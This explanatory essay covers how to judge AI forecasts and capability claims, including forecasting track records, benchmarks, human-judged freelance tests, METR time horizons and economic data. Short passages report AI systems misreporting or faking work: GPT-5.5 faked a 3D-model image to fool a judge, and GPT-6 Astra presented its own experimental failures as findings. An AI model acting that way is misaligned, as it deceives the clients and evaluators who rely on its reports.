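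The annual State of AI Report makes simpler predictions, around ten each year, and grades them a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial successes and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48 percent if only full hits count. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so they can't be given a Brier score, and 48 percent could be impressive if they were bold or poor if they were safe. The report also grades itself, although it publishes a reason for each verdict. For example, it graded a prediction about opposition to American data centres as a partial success because the opposition became a campaign issue, but the prediction had also said it would affect the 2026 election results.

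Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadline. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. An investor with a one-year deadline would have lost money on the prediction, but it would have been useful to a ministry planning industrial policy for the next decade.

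### Well-known failures

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction as a miss because radiologists were not obsolete by 2021. Hinton had evidence that computers could learn to recognise disease in images, but his advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, which a program's accuracy on images cannot establish.

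At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Elon Musk said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. Musk also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei predicted that it would be writing 90 percent of code by then. The Ledger marks both as misses. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, the only hit was the one about the gold medal in mathematics. But the Ledger covers the "loudest" predictions by design, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI predictions in general are right.

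Sceptics have made wrong predictions too, often by setting limits that AI soon passed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthroughs that AI made the next year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus and Hinton both misjudged what AI would do by a certain time, though Hinton's error was to set the date too early.

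### Which way the errors lean

Since 2022, most of these forecasts of test scores and company revenue have been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI more than specialists did. Company leaders and other enthusiasts more often set dates too early. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That rule may fit AI capabilities over the past 18 months, but Musk's robotaxi predictions would still have been too early with the extra time added.

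Predictions about how society will respond have a weaker record. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that reason in written steps and then act as agents, but he was mostly wrong to expect a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs. The State of AI Report's predictions about geopolitics were similarly weak. One was right, one was partly right and two were wrong, though four predictions are too few to show much. Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there hasn't been one.

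People sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They were also far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Bolder forecasts about technology are therefore not always more accurate, and the underestimates of AI need their own explanation.

Todd offers one explanation for why forecasters underestimated AI progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new trend continued. If others reasoned the same way, one surprise produced many of the errors. Ten forecasts that were too low for the same reason are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than ten separate mistakes. Anyone who now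 raises every forecast to compensate will overshoot if progress slows.

A good record on one kind of question may also be little help with another. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Based on their records, a finance ministry might reasonably raise a cautious panel's forecast of next year's test scores and allow extra time for a chief executive's predictions. But those records wouldn't justify much confidence in the same people's views on growth or unemployment in 2035.

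### Who gains from a claim

When there is little record to check, people often judge a forecast by who made it. A company selling shares gains if investors believe its products will transform the economy. Warnings of danger can help the company too, because a system powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds valuable. But a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to play down the same danger.

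Consultancies profit when managers fear being left behind. McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That is what the 63 uses it studied could be worth if companies adopted them. A client should ask how much of that value depends on reorganising the business, since consultancies sell that work.

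Safety advocates attract donations and political attention when danger seems near. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and called for a pause in the same post. They said they were publishing quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors. Their earlier conduct counts in their favour. In February, the group had reported that progress was slower than in its scenario and that its forecasts had moved later during 2025. This weakened its case for urgency, so advocates who only wanted to alarm people would have had little reason to publish it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

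Academic critics have incentives too. A professor known for exposing hype gets readers and invitations for it, and loses face by conceding that a company was right. Scholars may also have an interest in defending the methods or professions that AI threatens. Other academics build their careers on AI's promise and are tempted to overstate it.

Journalists have an incentive to present a revised forecast as a reversal, which makes a better story than a small adjustment. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described its researchers as "backpedaling" from a prediction that AI would "likely" automate coding by 2027. The researchers had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were already later than that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have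 changed since AI 2027*, complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage.

### When a false claim breaks the law

Regulators can punish some false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees investment firms, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it fed their personal data into AI that predicted which companies would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

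In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

Both cases concerned products that already existed, so officials could compare the advertising with what the companies had built or tested. Regulators can rarely challenge a prediction about 2030 unless they can show that the speaker invented the evidence or did not believe the prediction. Most hype about the future is therefore legal, and readers have to judge it themselves.

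### Why a motive is not a refutation

If someone has a motive to exaggerate, their word alone is less trustworthy, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence. But the motive does not show that their claim is false. A drug company profits from saying its drug works, and a well-run trial may show that it does.

Guessing from motives can lead to errors. Many of AI Digest's respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on the cybersecurity test because the scores might attract scrutiny. That is one reason their forecast was 20 points too low. Superforecasters, who had no obvious stake in the AI industry, also predicted AI's progress less accurately than the company leaders who were raising money to build it.

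A dispute among professional forecasters shows a better approach. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the test compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, and had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans.

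Each side stands to gain from its conclusion, so their motives do not settle which is right. Good Judgment's objection can be checked by having people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus did this in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap was far too small to be statistically significant, and was down from about 20 points a year earlier. Humans still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

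## Testing a claim about what AI can do

People can test a claim about what AI can do now, so they don't have to rely on the speaker's record. The tests fall into a rough order, from least to most like ordinary working conditions. A company's single demonstration comes first, followed by a score on a public benchmark and a score on questions that no model has seen. After those come tests in which people judge AI's attempts at paid work, or leave AI to do a job unsupervised. Each test is more realistic than the one before, but also slower and more expensive to run.

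### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows that a system has done something at least once. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that single request, the model made a video with a twist ending, and he thought the video was as good as a human expert's work.

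One such result is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something, but it is weak evidence that AI does it reliably. People who watch a demonstration usually don't know how many other attempts failed. Mollick's request also let the model choose a task that suited it, which a client who needs an advertisement for a tree-care company would not do. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, by a definition that leaves out most actual jobs. A short demonstration is unlikely to reveal the model's remaining weaknesses, which he says are no longer simple errors and are therefore harder to describe.

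### Benchmarks

A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its new model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. The team behind ARC-AGI-3 called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but warned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis*.

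A high score on a sound test shows that a system does well on tasks of that kind under the test's conditions. A test may be unsound if its questions and answers are on the internet, because they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. A company can also train its model on very similar questions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

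They also point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. An automated test can check whether new code runs correctly, but it can't easily check whether other programmers will want to maintain it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. The maintainers objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of their projects' conventions.

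Some tests are faulty. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in autumn 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A test score can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions because of its safeguards against misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on one graduate-level science test when a second Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. The higher figure is more relevant to a customer whose software automatically switches models after a refusal, and the lower one to a customer who has only Fable 5.

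Comparisons between models need the same care. MindStudio notes that OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9 percent with scores older models had earned under less favourable conditions. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI had also changed some comparison scores after publishing its announcement. One change raised an older model's ExploitBench score from 5.5 to 11.5 percent by using a setting customers could not buy. Another briefly made Astra's lead in mathematics look larger, although Astra's own score stayed the same.

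A developer can also run many attempts and publish only the best. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^20). Luck plays a large part in acceptance even for human authors. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

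A test score should also come with the time and cost per task and a human score for comparison. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads an index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That may be cheap for an overnight search through legal documents, but 45 minutes is too long for a customer waiting on the phone. OpenAI's announcement includes the time for one test of computer use, on which Astra scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task. A score of 70 percent on a tax test would be impressive if trained accountants scored 60 percent, but alarming if they scored 98 percent.

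### Questions that no model has seen

New, unpublished questions largely solve the problem of leaks. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists wrote the 71 research challenges in the CritPt benchmark and kept them unpublished to prevent leaks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

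This is strong evidence that AI can do expert calculations in theoretical physics, and it includes a cost and a human comparison. It is weaker evidence that AI can do the rest of a physicist's job, because each problem was well defined before the model received it. Physicists also have to find questions worth asking and notice when a question has no useful answer.

Famous open problems protect even better against leaks, since nobody knew the solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.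 In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Selective reporting matters less here, because a correct proof remains correct however many earlier attempts failed. But estimating how often AI can solve such problems, or at what cost, would still require counting the failures.

### Paid work judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a voice recording they supply. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's,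 and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

In October 2025, the best AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) scored 2.5 percent on the index. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the index's co-developer, later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

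Part of the rise to 15.8 percent probably came from the Center for AI Safety giving the newer agents professional design software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI "critic" that sent poor work back for revision. These changes make the index a better measure of what AI can do now, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

The average project was worth $600, and the center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 in model fees on each one. If every project had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950 in fees ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the professional charged. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, each success would cost about $360. A client would also have to pay someone to find the good deliverables among the bad ones.

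A high score on the index would show that AI can turn a written brief into work that a paying client would accept, but not that it can handle a client who changes the brief halfway through or a job that has no finished product. The human level is below 100 percent, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles. Its researchers graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. In the October 2026 round, the best two of six models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still call this a failure because the team would have rejected or revised every one of those deliverables from a colleague. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment that gave the models under study too little room to answer,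 so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, which again tested six models, none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. So models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently at real work.

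Epoch had already removed a task that AI could do, so the result that no model passed any task makes AI look less capable than it is. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks AI can do, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. The number of tasks it removes each year would be a better sign of progress.

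### Work without supervision

In the most demanding tests, people leave AI to finish a job and handle any problems itself. CRUX, a group of researchers from universities, government and non-profits, first asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains that this involves many steps besides writing code. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent published a breathing-exercise app almost on its own, with only two errors, at a cost of about $1,000. This shows that agents can get through a real company's procedures, but one app is not enough to show how often they would succeed.

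CRUX's second test was much harder. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

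The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty computing set-ups, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code that reproduced their results, but their judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such way existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

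Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. The median respondent gave the agents a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, which did not happen.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own answers to the same questions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, but they had recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and the team released the reviews. A rerun of one question with an OpenAI model produced similar failures. The age of the models is a more serious limit. Opus 4.8 scored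 8.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a fifth of Fable 5.2's score, so the rejections are weak evidence about what the best agents can do now.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. As emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, it uses the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

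P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80 percent chance on a three-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 48-hour task. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can work alone for 12 hours, or that anyone should trust it with a 12-hour job.

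OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from METR's revised figures that growth has sped up to about tenfold a year, doubling the horizon roughly every three and a half months. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

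METR's time horizon estimates become less certain as AI improves, because METR has too few long tasks and timing people on them is expensive. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range was still 2.3 times the central estimate.

It is also unclear how far the result applies outside software. When the Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. AI couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that take people hours. So the horizon is useful for tracking progress on software tasks, but forecasters can't use it alone to predict when AI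 will be able to do a month of an architect's work.

### Is progress faster where a computer can check the answer?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. This gap makes sense because companies train models partly by letting them make many attempts and reinforcing whatever led to success. A program can check a huge number of mathematical answers, but a person has to open and inspect each architectural drawing. Automatic checking also helps after training, since an agent can keep trying until its answer passes.

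The results in late 2026 fit this explanation quite well. AI has proved famous conjectures and solved 49 of 50 physics calculations, but no model met Epoch's standard on any of its tasks, and CRUX's reviewers rejected both papers. Even among tests that a computer can mark, progress is uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on its software index.

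The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against the idea that AI is improving slowly at open-ended work. People judge every project, and the top score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. One way to compare this with mathematics is by odds, the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. On the index, the odds rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. On the hard mathematics test that Todd followed, AI went from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, so the odds rose about 24-fold in nine months, from 0.67 to 15.7. AI improved faster at mathematics, but not by much. The comparison is crude, because the odds depend on how each test mixes easy and hard tasks, and because the freelance agents also got better tools.

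Kapoor and colleagues could answer that freelance projects are not very open-ended, because the client has already decided what to make and the agent only has to make it well. In CRUX's test, the agents failed at deciding which ideas deserved more work and when a result was good enough. This suggests that the important difference may be how much the task leaves the agent to decide, rather than whether a computer can mark the result.

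There is good evidence that AI is currently much better at well-specified tasks than at choosing and pursuing its own line of research. The evidence that this gap is growing is weaker. CRUX has published only one round of its research test, and at least two are needed to show a trend. The Remote Labor Index has the longest record of the human-judged tests here, and it shows rapid improvement.

The gap could also shrink if AI learned to judge open-ended work, because companies could then use AI judges in training. So far the judges aren't good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one that matched human ratings of older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while people scored it at 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model itself. In CRUX's test, the agents' AI reviewer correctly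 rejected every draft, but since both final papers were poor, the test doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

Forecasts of AI that rapidly improves itself depend heavily on how much of AI research AI can speed up. Suppose AI makes half of the work a hundred times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The research then takes 50.5 percent of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/100), so it goes only about twice as fast. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of AI progress requires open-ended research.

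### A checklist for an announcement

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 contains most of the kinds of evidence described above.

| Question | Answer for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Is it one success or a success rate? | Three working electronic devices and two solved problems in black-hole physics are individual successes. The 41.3 percent on freelance projects is a rate. |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | Not for the physics problems, which were open. The model also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, but mathematicians had already found the proof. |
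| Who or what marks the result? | A computer can check the Fermat proof. The freelance index relies on human evaluators. |
| What is the comparison? | On freelance work, a paid professional's deliverable, and about 21 percent for the next-best models listed. |
| What does it cost? | $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. O'Shei gives the more useful figure of $26.54 per benchmark task. |
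| Do outsiders find the same? | Partly. Hong found it well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work, but below the standard for staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the freelance result a large and important gain, but notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still leads on some tests in which a judge rates the work. |

This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Fable 5.2 can complete a large minority of well-specified freelance projects to a professional standard. It does not show that AI can replace freelancers, since Fable 5.2 failed on more than half of the projects and someone still has to find out which ones. But saying that Fable 5.2 is only good at passing tests would dismiss the projects it completed.

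## Checking whether AI has changed output and jobs so far

An AI system that can finish a freelance project raises output only if people use it and get more done as a result. Even if it saves one worker time, the firm may not produce more, for instance if colleagues spend just as long checking the AI's work. And if only a few firms produce more, the gains can be too small to notice in national statistics.

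### Trials with individual workers

Randomised trials assign access to AI by chance, so differences in workers' skill or enthusiasm are unlikely to explain the results. Early trials found large gains on short tasks. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent better. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes the effects on workers' productivity as mixed but generally positive.

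METR found instead that AI tools from early 2025 slowed developers down. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

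In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, while the new recruits took 4 percent less. For both groups, the margin of error ranges from a large saving to a 9 percent slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

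Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take a day without AI. AI cuts the time by 5 percent on seven of them and by 80 percent on the other three, for an average saving of 27.5 percent. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, the measured saving is only 5 percent.

Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. Some also chose different tasks when they had AI, so the time saved on a task may not match the value gained. Quoting the 19 percent slowdown as a fact about current AI would be a mistake, but METR's second trial doesn't provide a dependable figure to replace it.

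### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a quarter to nine-tenths, mainly because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of these estimates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) adds a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* cites recent figures from the US Census Bureau.

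| Who collected the figure | Share using AI | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90 percent | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation, according to 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. More than a third work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | 69 percent | Current use, according to executives at nearly 6,000 firms |
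| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9 percent | American business customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for an AI product that month |
| US Census Bureau, early October 2026 | 24.6 percent | American businesses that used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business, but most businesses are tiny. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that the share using AI was 40.7 percent among businesses with at least 250 employees. Ramp's figure misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

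Changes in the Census question make the trend harder to follow. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", because an executive order required the new name.

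A short dip in such a survey is weak evidence about the long run. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data, *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, which showed AI use among the largest firms falling from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Under the broader question, the share of these firms using AI then rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

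Most firms that use AI use it lightly. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. An executive who works 40 hours and becomes twice as fast during those 1.5 hours gains less than 4 percent of a week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, also found that adoption in the United States was widespread but shallow. The productivity gains that executives perceived were larger than the measured gains.

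### Does AI pay for the firms that buy it?

In 2025 newspapers widely reported that 95 percent of corporate AI projects fail. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's NANDA project based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of public announcements. By its count, about 60 percent of organisations had considered a custom AI tool, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into regular use with a measurable effect. The 95 percent therefore included organisations that had never tried such a tool. Of those that had run a pilot, a quarter succeeded, which is still a poor record but better than 5 percent. The figure also left out general chatbots, which 40 percent of the organisations had deployed.

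Larger surveys also find modest returns. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit. These results conflict less than they seem to, because McKinsey surveyed a more international group, with many people from very large organisations, and "some" could include a tiny increase. Neither survey measured what would have happened without AI.

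In October 2026 Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". His evidence, reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), was that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Slok also saw no sign of AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity.

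These figures make a large payoff outside technology unlikely so far, but they don't rule out a small one. They average heavy users of AI together with companies that barely use it. If a tenth of the 493 companies had raised revenue per worker by 5 percent, the average would have risen by about half a percent, which ordinary swings in sales could hide. AI could also cut costs without raising margins if competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers.

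Three months earlier, in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) had compared 321 occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found slower wage growth in occupations with heavy AI use and concluded that firms were gaining from AI by holding down pay. They estimated that workers were losing $28 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of a percent of US GDP, so the effect could be real without noticeably changing the average profit margin. However, wage growth slowed most among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and the end of that surge may explain part of the slowdown.

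Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to pay off eventually through higher productivity and profits. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expected AI to raise their firms' productivity, but by an average of only 1.4 percent over three years, or less than half a percent a year.

### National output

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown faster than its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images. They judge AI's effect on national productivity small so far, but expect it to become large and lasting.

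*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains in U.S. productivity. Productivity has tended to grow faster in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the national pickup.

Economists who study the same statistics still disagree. In February, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's productivity "liftoff" had begun, after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In July, Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The Chinese business outlet Yicai contrasted this with the view of Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who calculated that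 the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity and that this measure had fallen in 2026. Output per hour can rise because each worker has more equipment, so Mihov's measure is the better test of whether AI lets people produce more from the same resources. But one year's figure is noisy, and Brynjolfsson's case would need several more years of strong growth to become convincing.

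AI has had a clearer effect on spending. American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) finds that by the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Using a Federal Reserve model, Furman estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by then.

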